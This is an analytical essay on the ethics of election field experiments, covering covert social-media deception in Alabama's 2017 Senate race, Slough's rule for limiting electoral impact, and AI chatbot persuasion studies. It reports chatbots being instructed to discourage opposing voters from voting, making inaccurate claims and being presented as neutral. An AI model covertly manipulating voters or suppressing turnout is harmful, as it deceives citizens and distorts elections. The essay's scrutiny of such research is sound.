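Beerbohm, Davis and Kern (2020), in *The democratic limits of political experiments*, classify the democratic concerns that field experiments raise. They aim to lay out the structure of these concerns so that others can examine them, and do not try to justify any of them. But they argue that an experiment can be democratically objectionable even if it does not decide an election. If a class of campaign experiments is objectionable, they write, one reason is that it undermines citizens' *equal standing*, roughly the idea that no citizen counts for more than another in governing the country.

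For example, someone who votes twice in a landslide does not change who wins, but still takes a larger share of the decision than anyone else.

Ethics rules from medicine tend to miss wrongs of this kind. Whitfield (2019), in *Toward a Separate Ethics of Political Field Experiments*, argues that those rules deal with harm to individuals but give little guidance on political legitimacy or collective decisions. One of them, *clinical equipoise*, allows a medical trial only if patients in each group are equally likely to do well. The Montana postcard would easily pass this test, since receiving it left a voter personally no better or worse off. But the test doesn't address whether the researchers should have brought party politics into a nonpartisan election. Whitfield does not want to end election experiments and believes they can meet these challenges, given better principles.

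### Influence over a shared decision

An experimenter often has far more influence over an election than an ordinary citizen. A Montanan who disliked the postcard could complain to neighbours or write to a newspaper, but could not send a reply to the other 102,779 people who got it.

Experiments can also make citizens unequal. If researchers give a voter guide to half of a town, the other half vote knowing less than their neighbours because of a random draw they don't know about.

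Neither complaint is enough to condemn all election experiments. Everyone in a democracy gets one vote, but rich donors and well-known columnists have much more influence than most people on the debate beforehand. Campaigns also spread information less evenly than a random draw does, because they target the voters most useful to them. The objection is more convincing when the experimenter controls a channel that nobody else can match, as Facebook did. It is weak against the study of social media creators, in which a small number of volunteers followed accounts that anyone could watch and criticize.

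Another complaint is that experimenters treat voters' political judgement as research material. Someone who argues about politics usually wants the other person to reach the right conclusion, and may be persuaded in return. An experimenter wants to learn which message works, and a voter who reaches the wrong conclusion is just as useful for that purpose. Johnson draws a similar contrast between activists and researchers.

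Most of the objection to outsiders experimenting on an electorate does not apply when participants consent, because they have knowingly chosen to let the study use their judgement. The objection therefore adds little to the case for consent.

### The 2017 Alabama Senate race

In December 2017, Doug Jones, a Democrat, won a special election for the US Senate in Alabama by 21,924 votes out of more than 1.3 million. Several women had accused his Republican opponent, Roy Moore, of pursuing them when they were teenagers. A year later, newspapers revealed that Democratic technologists had secretly used social media to help Jones, copying methods that Russia had used in the 2016 presidential election. There is no evidence that Jones knew. Jones (2019) attached the articles to a complaint asking the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to investigate.

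The operation, called Project Birmingham, had a budget of $100,000 in a race that cost about $51 million. The money came from Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman gave $750,000 to a small company, American Engagement Technologies, which passed $100,000 to Jonathon Morgan and other researchers, according to *LinkedIn Co-Founder Apologizes for Deception in Alabama Senate Race*, Pulse Uganda's reprint of a New York Times article. Morgan ran New Knowledge, a cybersecurity firm that later wrote a report on Russian interference for the Senate Intelligence Committee.

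The organizers created a Facebook page that seemed to belong to conservative Alabamians and used it to endorse Mac Watson, a write-in candidate who might take votes from Moore. Thousands of Twitter accounts that looked Russian also began following Moore, and some news outlets reported this.

Those involved disagree about nearly everything else. BuzzFeed News obtained an internal report that the head of American Engagement Technologies reportedly said his company had prepared with New Knowledge. Morgan (2018), in *New Knowledge Research in Alabama*, replied that another firm had mixed up his research with activity that New Knowledge had no part in. New Knowledge later gave the Federal Election Commission its own account, which appears in the commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022).

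| | Internal report | Morgan and New Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "influence the outcome" of the race | To learn how such tactics work, and whether "counter messaging" reduces polarization |
| Facebook page | Used to divide Republicans and boost Watson | Mainly shared links to mainstream news |
| Russian-looking followers | Part of a "false flag" operation against Moore | Nothing to do with them |
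| Effect | "Enormous effect" on Republican turnout | Designed to have "almost no impact" |

Neither side's account is very reliable. Morgan told The New York Times that the page did nothing on Watson's behalf, but New Knowledge later reported spending $1,078 to promote posts about him. Morgan also told The Washington Post that he had bought a few retweets for less than $10, but New Knowledge denied using Twitter at all in its Alabama work. The internal report contained no data to support the "enormous effect", and the person who leaked it to BuzzFeed News thought some of its claims were overblown. Craig Timberg, who covered the story for the Post, said in an interview carried by NHPR that nobody wanted to "own" the project.

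The project probably did not decide the race. Watson got only a few hundred votes, so the margin would have barely changed even if the page had taken all of them from Moore. The internal report describes an effort to influence 650,000 voters. The 2020 advertising campaign against Donald Trump may have lowered turnout among his supporters by 0.3 percentage points. If the project had done the same among all 650,000 voters, Moore would have lost about 2,000 votes, less than a tenth of the margin.

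### Why the word "experiment" was no excuse

Morgan called the project "a small experiment". BuzzFeed News found that the internal report did not call the effort an experiment, although it did mention having "experimented with" Russian tactics. None of these accounts mentions a control group. Without one, the organizers could count followers and likes but could not learn whether they had changed anyone's vote.

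Research that exposes manipulation can help voters defend themselves, but only if they hear about it, and the public learned nothing from this work until insiders talked. In September 2018, the organizers presented the results at an off-the-record meeting in Washington, where at least one guest, the Times reporter Scott Shane, had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The choice of Alabama also supports the complaint that experimenters treat voters as material. New Knowledge wanted to run its study in a real election and picked Alabama's 2017 Senate race because there were few other federal elections that year.

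In the last two weeks of the race, another group of Democrats covertly spent $100,000 posing as Baptists who supported Moore and wanted to ban alcohol. They hoped that their Facebook page, "Dry Alabama", would drive away Republicans who drank. Matt Osborne, who worked on the project, defended it as a way to win and claimed a "moral imperative" to do whatever winning took. Voters faced the same kind of deception from both projects, whether the people behind it wanted to learn or to win. Bob Garfield, a host of the radio programme On the Media, compared Morgan's explanation to researching airport security by hijacking a plane. The comparison exaggerates the danger, but Garfield is right that wanting to understand a wrong does not justify committing it.

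The research label did have some legal effect. The Federal Election Commission's *MUR #7562* records that the commission dismissed the case by a vote of 6–0 in January 2022. In deciding that New Knowledge's major purpose was not to elect candidates, the commission accepted the firm's phrase "small research project" as apparently accurate. Watson did not seem to have raised or spent enough money to count legally as a candidate, and the commission could not find a copy of the Facebook page to check for express advocacy. In Montana, by contrast, Motl did not treat the researchers more favorably for being academics. The federal commission was applying campaign finance law, and its decision does not imply that the deception was acceptable.

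### Public trust

Hoffman apologized and said he had not known how the organizers were using his money, and Facebook closed five accounts. The loss of trust was harder to repair. Shane said he would never again look at an American political page on Facebook without wondering whether the other side had made it. Moore's campaign manager, Rich Hobson, thought that any of these tricks "could make a difference". He is probably wrong about this project, but nobody can prove that he is, and covert tests give the losing side a reason to doubt a fair result.

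The discovery was also awkward for the experts, because New Knowledge's report on Russian deception came out in the same week as the news that its chief executive had tried something similar. Humphreys (2015), in *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation*, argues that professional ethics should meet the expectations of the people on whom a profession depends. For doctors these are mainly patients, but for social scientists they include the wider public and the officials who use their findings. A covert election test can therefore harm other researchers even if it does no measurable harm to voters.

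How much trust such discoveries destroy, and for how long, is uncertain. A secret experiment also does this damage only if someone finds out. The argument's defenders therefore need to add that people are entitled to know who is trying to influence their elections, which makes the concealment wrong even if no one discovers it.

Disclosure would have prevented most of what was wrong in Alabama. If the people running the page had named their funders and said that they were testing messages on conservatives, few people would have mistaken it for their neighbours' work. But the Montana researchers named their universities, in small print under a state seal, and still caused an outcry.

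### Who counts as an outsider

Most of the people behind the two Alabama projects lived far from the state, and the two donors who paid for Dry Alabama were Virginians. Critics consider this worse than interference by locals because outsiders don't have to live with the consequences. Humphreys raises a related worry about research in developing countries, where academics from wealthy institutions may manipulate poorer citizens in order to study questions that hardly interest those citizens.

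But being an outsider is a matter of degree. A Virginian has a real stake in who represents Alabama in the US Senate, because senators vote on laws for the whole country, while a Californian has much less stake in who sits on Montana's Supreme Court. Dry Alabama was dishonest even though Osborne lived in Alabama.

A rule against all outside influence would also forbid too much. National newspapers cover local races, charities register voters in states where they have no office, and foreign-owned platforms decide which political posts people see. National coverage of the accusations against Moore surely affected more votes than either covert project. But the people a newspaper criticizes can answer, because it publishes under its own name and shows every reader the same article. They cannot answer an experimenter who secretly gives different messages to different voters.

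Researchers could also work with local partners, who may spot dangers that outsiders miss. Humphreys warns that a partner organization's staff may find it hard to refuse researchers they depend on for money or expertise. They also may not realize that a study is too small to give a clear answer. He suggests a written agreement, an explanation of how likely the study is to detect an effect, and mock tables of results that show partners what it will test. Watson, who lived in Alabama and accepted the page's help, had none of these protections. The page's operators refused to meet him, and the page vanished the day after the vote.

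Even a well-informed partner speaks only for itself. Local partners make an outsider's mistakes less likely without making the outsider accountable to voters.

Experimenters can also reply that citizens need to understand manipulation to govern themselves. This is a good reason to publish studies, but Humphreys thinks researchers are probably the wrong people to judge the value of their own findings. People may also disagree about whether a finding is valuable. A discovery that handing out favours wins elections, for example, would be useful to both reformers and corrupt politicians.

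Despite these replies, the objection still counts against experimenters who hide their role or whose influence nobody else can match or answer. It gives little reason to stop a small, open study of volunteers, even if the researchers come from far away.

### An AI company with users in many countries

A company that uses one AI system to answer voters' questions in dozens of countries is an outsider in nearly all of them. It cannot avoid influencing elections, because whatever its system tells people about parties and candidates may affect their votes. Zittrain worried about a company that favours one side, but the complaint about unequal influence applies even to a company that doesn't care who wins. A voter who stops using the product still lives under a government that other users helped to choose.

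Suppose the company wants to try a new way of comparing parties' policies, and a country with three million voters, 600,000 of whom use the product, is about to hold an election. If the company tests the new version on a random 1% of its users worldwide, it will reach about 6,000 of those voters. If it tests the new version in that country first, because the market is small and convenient, it will reach all 600,000, a fifth of the electorate. Both may be small tests for the company, but the second repeats New Knowledge's mistake of choosing an election because it was available.

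Equal standing requires the company to treat citizens alike and to limit its influence over their decision, and these requirements can conflict. Giving everyone the new version treats citizens alike but increases the company's influence. Giving it to a few limits that influence, but neighbours who ask the same question get different answers. When a change could favour a party, limiting influence seems more important, so the company should keep the test small or wait until after the vote. When the change corrects a wrong polling date, equal treatment matters more, and the company should give everyone the right date at once.

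Local advice would help, but suitable advisers differ by country. An election commission may be independent in one country and answer to the ruling party in another, where journalists or civic groups might be safer partners. The company would also need to examine each election separately, because a test that looks negligible in the company's worldwide figures can reach a large share of voters in a small country.

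## The view that a test is acceptable if it cannot change who wins

People who hold a fourth view accept live experiments, even on voters who haven't consented, if the design, especially the share of the electorate it reaches, leaves practically no chance of changing who wins. They argue that a changed result does far more harm than an unwanted message, because it harms the losing candidate, that candidate's supporters and many of the people the winner will govern. Before an election, researchers can estimate the risk that a test will change the result.

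### What the profession's principles allow

In 2017 the American Political Science Association (APSA), the main professional body for political scientists in the United States, asked a committee to identify ethical principles for research on people, according to *Principles and Guidance*, an APSA page for members. APSA asked whether researchers should use no more subjects than they need to detect the effect they expect, and whether a study needs special justification if even that number could alter an election result.

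The American Political Science Association's council adopted its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* in April 2020. Under this guidance, researchers should generally get informed consent from the people their work directly engages, especially if the risk is more than minimal or people might well refuse. They may sometimes proceed without consent, for instance when the risk is minimal, but should explain that decision when they publish.

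Under a separate APSA principle, researchers should not compromise the integrity of elections or other political processes without the consent of the people they directly engage. APSA allows an exception if the study has only a minimal risk of affecting political outcomes. It gives the example of researchers who place Facebook ads that copy a campaign's advertising. It considers the risk to society minimal if the ads add nothing false or misleading and the researchers don't act "at a scale liable to alter electoral outcomes".

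This principle does not usually apply to studies of what a campaign or charity would do anyway. Researchers must still consider the wider effects of such a partnership and disclose their part in it. They cannot escape responsibility by creating and funding an organization to act as the partner. Slough thinks the exemption is too generous, because random assignment can move a partner's messages from one district to another.

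APSA offers these principles as a guide to reflection and sets no numerical limit on a study's scale. EGAP (2020), a network of researchers who mostly run field experiments, commented on the committee's report that political scientists are also citizens with a stake in politics. That description fits a professor who canvasses for a candidate, and APSA exempts political activity outside research, but it is less convincing for a professor who uses a grant to write to 100,000 strangers in another state.

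Desposato (2014), in *Ethics and research in comparative politics*, suggested that consent might resolve most of the problem. If every Montanan had been invited to take part and only those who agreed had received the postcard, he doubted that anyone would have been upset. But the recipients' agreement would not have protected the candidates or the voters who declined. Desposato also cited the political scientist Brigitte Zimmerman, who argues that any experiment that changes a result harms somebody, because one candidate can win only if another loses. By 2016 he was advising researchers to be cautious by keeping samples small and checking polls where they exist, advice that Slough's 2024 article turns into a calculation.

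### How Slough's rule works

Suppose a district has 50,000 registered voters, and researchers want to give 1,000 of them a chatbot that nobody would otherwise have offered. The *saturation*, S, is the share of registered voters whose exposure changes because of the experiment. Here S is 2%. In a partner experiment, S also includes voters who miss out on something they would otherwise have received.

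The *maximum aggregate electoral impact* (MAEI) is the most that the experiment could add to or subtract from the expected winner's vote, as a share of registered voters. Let *a* be the share of the 1,000 who would have voted for the expected winner without the chatbot. At one extreme, the chatbot drives all of them away, and the winner loses a × S. At the other, it wins over everybody else, and the winner gains (1 − a) × S. The MAEI is the larger of these:

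MAEI = S × max(a, 1 − a)

If half of the 1,000 support the expected winner, the MAEI is 1%. If all or none of them do, it is 2%. Researchers who know nothing about these people's politics can use 2%.

Because published studies report average effects, Slough assumes that every affected voter could switch their vote. An average close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, and the average in one election may be a poor guide to the next.

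The winner's margin has to be more than twice the MAEI because each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up changes the gap by two votes. In the example, the experiment could not change the result if the margin is more than 4% of registered voters, or 2% if the 1,000 are evenly split.

The lower figure can be too low. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 would have voted for the leader and 500 would have stayed at home, but the chatbot persuades them all to vote for the runner-up. The leader loses 500 votes and the runner-up gains 1,000, so the gap shrinks by 1,500 votes, or 3%. The higher figure of 4% covers every possibility.

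Nobody knows the margin in advance, so the researchers need a forecast with a stated uncertainty. Slough tells them to find the value that the margin has only a 5% chance of falling below, and to go ahead only if twice the MAEI is smaller than that. Suppose the forecast is a win by 12% of registered voters, with a typical error of five percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 5% chance that the margin will be below 3.8%. Twice the MAEI is 4%, so the experiment narrowly fails, but it would pass with 940 people instead of 1,000. If the typical error were eight points, the favourite would have more than a 5% chance of losing, and an experiment of any size would fail.

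An experiment that passes has less than a 5% chance of changing the winner, because the race would have to be unexpectedly close and the experiment would also need to have close to its largest possible effect.

The calculation so far assumes that only the 1,000 people with the chatbot can react to it. If they might influence others in their households, the researchers have to count those people too, and estimate how many voters further away could hear about it. If 1% of the other 49,000 voters could be influenced, that adds 490 people and raises the affected share from 2% to about 3%. If the experiment could influence everyone in the district, the MAEI is at least as large as the winner's entire vote. The winner's lead can never be larger than that, so no experiment would pass in a contested race.

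### What passes in practice

Slough looked at the designs of 129 election experiments registered in two public databases. Only two discussed whether the experiment could change who won. Some of the other researchers may have considered this without writing it down, but readers cannot check.

Published articles also often leave out the numbers needed to estimate the MAEI. Slough examined 14 studies that gave voters information about politicians and could estimate it for only six. In one of those six, researchers visited every household in 142 Philippine villages, which Slough takes to be nearly half the villages in 12 municipalities. Doubling the average MAEI gives between 47% and 95% of registered voters, and few elections are won by a margin that large.

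To see how much research the rule would permit, Slough applied it to Colorado's 2018 elections. It would have barred any experiment in 33 of the 65 state house districts and two of the seven US House districts, because forecasts of the winner there were too uncertain. The state house forecasts used only party registration and past results, so better forecasts might have allowed experiments in more districts. In the safer districts, researchers could treat enough individuals to learn something, but very few whole precincts, especially in state house races.

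Poor forecasts can rule out even a tiny experiment. In 2016, researchers in Brazil gave 2,400 voters in 46 municipalities information about their local governments, an average of 52 people per municipality. By Slough's estimate, only 11 of the municipalities passed, mainly because the margin in the previous mayoral election barely predicted the next one. One of the mayors won by five votes, which suggests that such a strict standard was not excessive.

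A ballot also contains many contests, and an experiment can be safe in one and risky in another. In New Haven in 1998, Gerber and Green's experiment encouraged about 18,600 people to vote, about 35% of the city's registered voters but only 1% of the state's. The experiment met this standard in the races for governor and US senator. But the contest for attorney general was decided by 2,684 votes, so in principle the experiment could have changed the winner, though Slough considers this highly unlikely.

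Proportional representation creates a similar problem because a few votes can decide the last seat. In the Philippines in 2013, 58 seats went to small parties through a national vote. An experiment with two of these parties reached neighbourhoods with only 0.2% of the country's registered voters, but that was ten times the margin between the party that won the last seat and the next one.

### Montana under the rule

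Nobody else would have sent the Montana postcard, so every recipient counts as exposed because of the experiment. The researchers sent it to 102,780 of the state's 674,264 registered voters, or 15.2%. Twice the MAEI is therefore between 15.2% and 30.5%. The official results are in the Montana Secretary of State's *2014 Statewide General Election Canvass* (2014).

| Race | Winner's votes | Loser's votes | Margin | Share of registered voters |
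|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice v. Herbert | 236,963 | 65,404 | 171,559 | 25.4% |
| Wheat v. VanDyke | 195,303 | 134,904 | 60,399 | 9.0% |

The experiment fails in the Wheat race whatever one assumes about the recipients, but whether it passes in the Rice race depends on who they were. About 35% of registered voters chose Rice, and if the recipients were typical, twice the MAEI is 19.8% and the experiment passes. It fails if more than about 83% of recipients were on the same side.

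These margins were known only after the election, so the researchers had to rely on the June primary. In a partial count published by Montana Public Radio (2014), Wheat led VanDyke by 24 percentage points. About half of registered voters voted in this race in November. At that turnout, Wheat's June lead would have equaled about 12% of registered voters, still less than 15.2%. The researchers could therefore have ruled out the experiment with the evidence they already had, even before hearing about any outside spending or allowing for forecasting error.

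Showing that their study could not change who won would not have helped the researchers legally. In his ruling as Montana Commissioner of Political Practices, Motl called it "even more naive" to think that undisclosed vote-seeking is acceptable when a race isn't close.

### Facebook as a partner experiment

Slough classifies the 2010 Facebook experiment as a partner experiment. One of the researchers told Slough that Facebook would otherwise have shown every user the full message with friends' faces. If so, the experiment changed what users saw only in the control group and the group that got the message without the faces. These 1,224,140 people made up about 2% of the users in the study and 0.9% of the country's registered voters. If they were spread evenly across districts, twice the MAEI was between 0.9% and 1.8% in each, and most races would pass.

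The answer depends heavily on what Facebook would have done without the researchers. If it would have shown no message, the experiment changed what 60.7 million people saw, or 44% of registered voters. Twice the MAEI then rises to between 44% and 88%, and almost no contested race would pass. The experiment can therefore look cautious or reckless depending on one person's account of Facebook's plans, which outsiders can't easily check.

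The influence of friends also complicates the favourable account. Bond and colleagues attributed most of the extra votes to close friends, of whom each user had about ten. If each of the 1.2 million users could affect ten others, the experiment could have influenced up to 13.5 million people, or about a tenth of registered voters. Twice the MAEI would then be as high as 20%. Slough does not reach a final verdict on the experiment.

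Because Facebook ran the test nationwide, it also could not avoid close races. In a district with 3,000 registered voters, about 27 people would have had their message withheld or altered, and the two Vermont House seats were each decided by a single vote.

### An AI texting programme with a holdout

Suppose a campaign plans to have an AI assistant text 200,000 of the 500,000 registered voters in a congressional district. A political scientist persuades the campaign to leave out a random 5% of those 200,000 voters. The experiment changes what happens to 10,000 people, so the saturation is 2% and twice the MAEI is between 2% and 4%. If the forecast gives only a 5% chance of a margin below 6%, the experiment passes. If the political scientist had thought up the programme and paid for it, all 190,000 people who got texts would count, and twice the MAEI would be between 38% and 76%.

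The result would change if the campaign sent the 10,000 spare texts to other voters. The experiment would then change the exposure of 20,000 people, twice the MAEI would be between 4% and 8%, and the study would fail on the cautious figure. Researchers who arrange a holdout should therefore get the campaign to agree not to redirect the messages.

### Worst cases and likely effects

The most obvious objection to Slough's rule is that no experiment changes every vote it could affect. For each example, the table compares the worst case with a rough estimate of the likely change in the gap between the candidates.

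| Experiment | People affected | Worst case | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana postcard | 102,780 | 205,560 votes | 5,700 votes |
| Facebook, average US House district | 2,800 | 5,600 votes | 16 votes |
| AI texting holdout | 10,000 | 20,000 votes | 5 votes |

For Montana, the estimate assumes that 55% of recipients voted, as registered voters did overall, and that the postcard moved one in twenty of those voters from Wheat to VanDyke. This probably overstates the effect, yet it amounts to less than a tenth of Wheat's margin. For Facebook, the estimate assumes that the full message produced 340,000 votes among 60 million people, so withholding all or part of it from 1.2 million people reduced turnout by about 7,000 votes nationwide. Those votes would have been split between the parties, so the effect on the gap was probably even smaller. For the texting programme, the estimate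 assumes that one unsent text in a hundred would have started a conversation, and that one conversation in twenty would have gained the campaign a vote.

The worst case is 36 times the estimate in Montana and 4,000 times in the texting example. A rule this cautious will block studies that pose almost no danger.

Slough's worry about relying on past effects is still reasonable. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* analysed messages that users of the app OutVote sent to friends before the 2018 midterms. It estimated that the messages raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3. Ten thousand such messages could produce from 120 to 1,530 extra votes. The app did not use AI, and researchers have even less experience with chatbots that voters use for a whole campaign.

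Researchers could publish both numbers. If a study fails Slough's test but even its largest plausible effect is a small fraction of the forecast margin, they would have a case for going ahead. They would have to make that case openly, so critics could dispute its assumptions. If they published only the expected effect, they would be tempted to choose a low estimate.

### Changing a model for everyone

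Suppose 12% of registered voters use a chatbot to learn about an election, and its developer replaces the underlying model for all of them in October. Twice the MAEI is then between 12% and 24% of registered voters, which is more than the margin in many contested races. If the developer first tries the new model on a random 5% of users, the model reaches 0.6% of registered voters, and twice the MAEI falls to between 0.6% and 1.2%.

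Slough's rule applies only to the small test, because Slough argues that researchers have a duty to protect communities from the harms of research and that this duty doesn't extend to other activities. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule by skipping the test and releasing the model to everybody, which would be perverse if the aim is to protect the election. The developer should do the same calculation for any change that could affect what voters hear about parties and candidates, whether or not the change is randomized.

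The developer would first have to decide which changes count as interventions. The MAEI is calculated as if any intervention could change any vote, so it treats a new way of comparing manifestos the same as a faster spelling checker. If the developer counted every change, it could hardly update its product, since there is usually an election somewhere. The old model may also be worse, and leaving a known error about polling dates in place also affects turnout.

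Spillovers are a bigger problem for tests of AI than for tests of letters, because people post screenshots of a chatbot's answers and journalists report the strange ones. If a developer believes that such reports could influence every voter, no test in a contested race is acceptable under this view, however few people take part. But it would be absurd to forbid a trial with ten users only because a screenshot from it might go viral.

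It would be more sensible for a developer to estimate an upper limit on the spillover and justify it. But this guess can add more to the affected share of voters than the test itself does. In the trial that reaches 0.6% of voters, assuming that 1% of the others could be influenced raises the affected share to about 1.6%. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing features that people use privately and avoiding ones that produce posts for sharing.

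### Many small tests

Slough's formula covers one experiment at a time, but a large technology company may run many tests at once, and several campaigns may be running their own in the same district. If each of 20 tests affects a different 1% of registered voters, twice the MAEI is between 1% and 2% for each test, so each would pass in a race with a threshold of 5%. Together, the tests affect 20% of registered voters and would fail, because twice their combined MAEI is between 20% and 40%.

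The likely combined effect depends on whether the tests help the same candidate. Suppose 20 tests each change the gap between two candidates by 20 votes. If each test is equally likely to help either candidate, the effects will mostly cancel out, and the combined change will typically be about 90 votes. If all 20 tests help the same candidate, the change will be 400 votes. That could easily happen with turnout reminders on a service whose users favour one party.

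Small effects can also accumulate across districts. Suppose a test shifts the margin by ten votes toward one candidate, in a race where every result from a 2,500-vote win to a 2,500-vote loss for that candidate is equally likely. The test changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have tied or lost by fewer than ten votes. The chance of that is about ten in 5,000, or 0.2%, which most people would call negligible. But if the company runs the test in 500 such races, it should expect to change the winner in one of them, and nobody would be able to tell which one.

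The Montana project was one of several. The researchers' California mailers went to just two congressional districts, according to Boise State Public Radio (2014), or about 71,500 to each. If each district had about 506,000 registered voters, the average for a US House district in Colorado, the mailers equaled about 14% of registered voters, almost as high a share as in Montana.

Whoever is responsible for several tests should therefore add up the people those tests affect in each district and estimate the chance that the tests as a whole change at least one election result. A company can do this for its own tests, but not for tests that campaigns and academics do not disclose.

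### Safe seats, margins and other objections

If researchers follow the rule, they will mostly study safe seats and large districts. Voters there may respond differently, because they hear less from campaigns or think their vote matters less. A chatbot that has a large effect in a quiet race may have none in a state where voters have already seen hundreds of advertisements. Many researchers have also preferred local elections, where voters know little and information can make a difference, but the rule is hardest to satisfy in small electorates.

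Slough accepts this limitation and points out that political scientists already work with the opposite one. A popular method compares places where a candidate barely won with places where a similar candidate barely lost. It produces evidence only about close races, but few people consider it worthless for that reason. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to discard the rule altogether, but it does little to help people who want to know how AI affects the elections whose results it is most likely to change.

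The rule also treats a win with 51% of the vote as equivalent to a win with 60%. But parties use margins to decide where to spend money next time, and governments may reward the places that supported them. In some authoritarian countries, the size of the victory can matter more than the victory itself. Slough acknowledges these effects and notes that researchers could use the MAEI with a stricter rule, such as one that limits any change in the margin to half a percentage point. An experiment can also influence the next election, which may be closer, if people keep habits they formed in this one.

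Others make the opposite objection, that a changed result could be good, for instance if an experiment exposes a corrupt mayor. Slough replies that anyone sure of this has little reason to run an experiment, since a control group withholds the information from some voters it might have swayed. Trying to improve the result is compatible with running an experiment only under narrow conditions. The researchers must know which result is better and that their message makes it more likely. They must also be unable to reach everyone, and have no better way than chance of choosing whom to reach.

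Finally, the rule permits things that most people would condemn. A chatbot that posed as a rape victim to 500 voters in a landslide election would pass. So would a small experiment to find the most manipulative instructions for a chatbot, even if every campaign then copied them, because neither Slough nor APSA counts what people later do with the findings. The calculation can therefore give researchers a reason not to run an experiment, but they need other reasons to run one. Slough does not claim that passing is enough to make an experiment ethical, and APSA's scale clause also excludes false and misleading information.

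## Whether consenting volunteers can supply the evidence

Passing Slough's test removes one objection to an experiment, but researchers still need a reason to experiment on people who haven't agreed. The usual reason is that there is no other way to learn how AI affects voters. If willing participants can supply the same evidence, the main justification for covert tests no longer holds. Since 2024, researchers have tried persuasive chatbots on tens of thousands of volunteers, some during election campaigns.

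### Chatbots that argued for real candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a real campaign. In late August and early September 2024, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans from two online survey panels. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump), gave their chance of voting, and wrote about the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot had the participant's answers and could search online. After three rounds of messages, participants answered the same questions again.

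The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. The last column of the table compares people who talked to rival chatbots, adjusting for how they had planned to vote. In Canada, for example, talking to Mark Carney's chatbot instead of Pierre Poilievre's raised the share who said they would vote for Carney by 8.4 percentage points.

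| Election | Participants | Gain in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 points |

The American conversations moved people by two or three points on the scale from 0 to 100. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American for *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The researchers suggest that Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew so much about Trump.

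Another 501 people, in Massachusetts, discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Their support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group, according to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article.

Much of the chatbots' effect depended on their use of facts. In Canada, talking to the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised stated votes for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to each person made no significant difference.

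Some of these facts were wrong, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The researchers had another AI system score statements for accuracy from 0 to 100, and checked its scores against those of a politically balanced group of people. One pro-Harris statement scored 25 because it credited Harris with a health insurance policy that her campaign had dropped. But a passage that praised Harris's transparency scored 0, mainly because it was subjective and biased. The scores therefore reflect bias as well as error, so it is hard to say how many claims were false.

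The evidence that the effects lasted is weaker than it first appears. In October and early November, 1,936 of the Americans answered the questions again, on average 41 days after their conversation. People who had moved further at first were still further from their original position, and the researchers estimated from this that about a third of the effect remained. When they directly compared people who had talked to the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots, about a quarter of the original difference in candidate preference was left, which could easily have been due to chance. Harris still led in stated votes among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, but Trump had gained nothing from the pro-Trump one.

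### Would the study pass a consent test?

The participants had joined a study and knew they were talking to an AI. According to the study's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that they wanted to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". They did not explain until the debriefing that they had instructed it to change people's preferences. This contradicts Nature Asia's report that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

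The false statement is hard to reconcile with the Belmont Report, which allows researchers to withhold some facts but does not clearly allow them to state a false one. It also concerned the fact most likely to make participants wary, and it may not have been necessary. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 21 points, so researchers can apparently disclose a chatbot's agenda and still measure a large effect.

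The researchers also instructed each American chatbot to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. For the second task, they supplied reasons not to vote: voting takes time, one vote won't change the result, and abstaining can be a protest or the responsible choice for somebody who feels badly informed.

Vargiu and Nai, who peer-reviewed the article and later wrote a commentary on it, asked whether this muddled the chatbots' message. The researchers agreed that it might have, and had removed the instruction before the Canadian experiment. Their exchange was about design, but the instruction was also the most ethically doubtful part of the study, because people who agree to discuss an election with a neutral AI have not agreed to let it talk them out of voting.

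The attempt seems to have failed. People who talked to the rival candidate's chatbot barely changed their stated chance of voting, and the estimates rule out an average fall of even one point. The chatbots raised the stated chance of voting by more than two points among their own candidate's supporters. But the researchers could not have known this in advance, and the research review committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had declared the American study exempt.

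### Would it pass an outcome test?

The study posed much less risk to the election itself. The researchers assigned chatbots at random, so 1,174 Americans heard the case for Harris and 1,132 heard the case for Trump. If every change in stated votes had lasted until election day, Harris would have gained about 25 votes nationwide from the first group, and Trump about 16 from the second.

If the researchers had recruited evenly by population, about 40 participants would have lived in Wisconsin, the closest state in 2024. In the worst case, all of them would have switched candidates, changing the gap by 80 votes at most. Trump won the state by about 29,000. A strict reading of Slough's rule would still have barred the study there, because no one could confidently predict the winner that August. The rule is too rigid if it forbids 40 conversations in a state with millions of voters.

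An experiment can more easily change the result in a smaller district. Canadians elect their members of Parliament in 343 districts, so the Canadian experiment had between four and five participants per district on average. One district, Terrebonne in Quebec, was officially decided by a single vote. The study may have had no participants there, and any it did have probably didn't change sides, but even one participant could change the result of a race that close.

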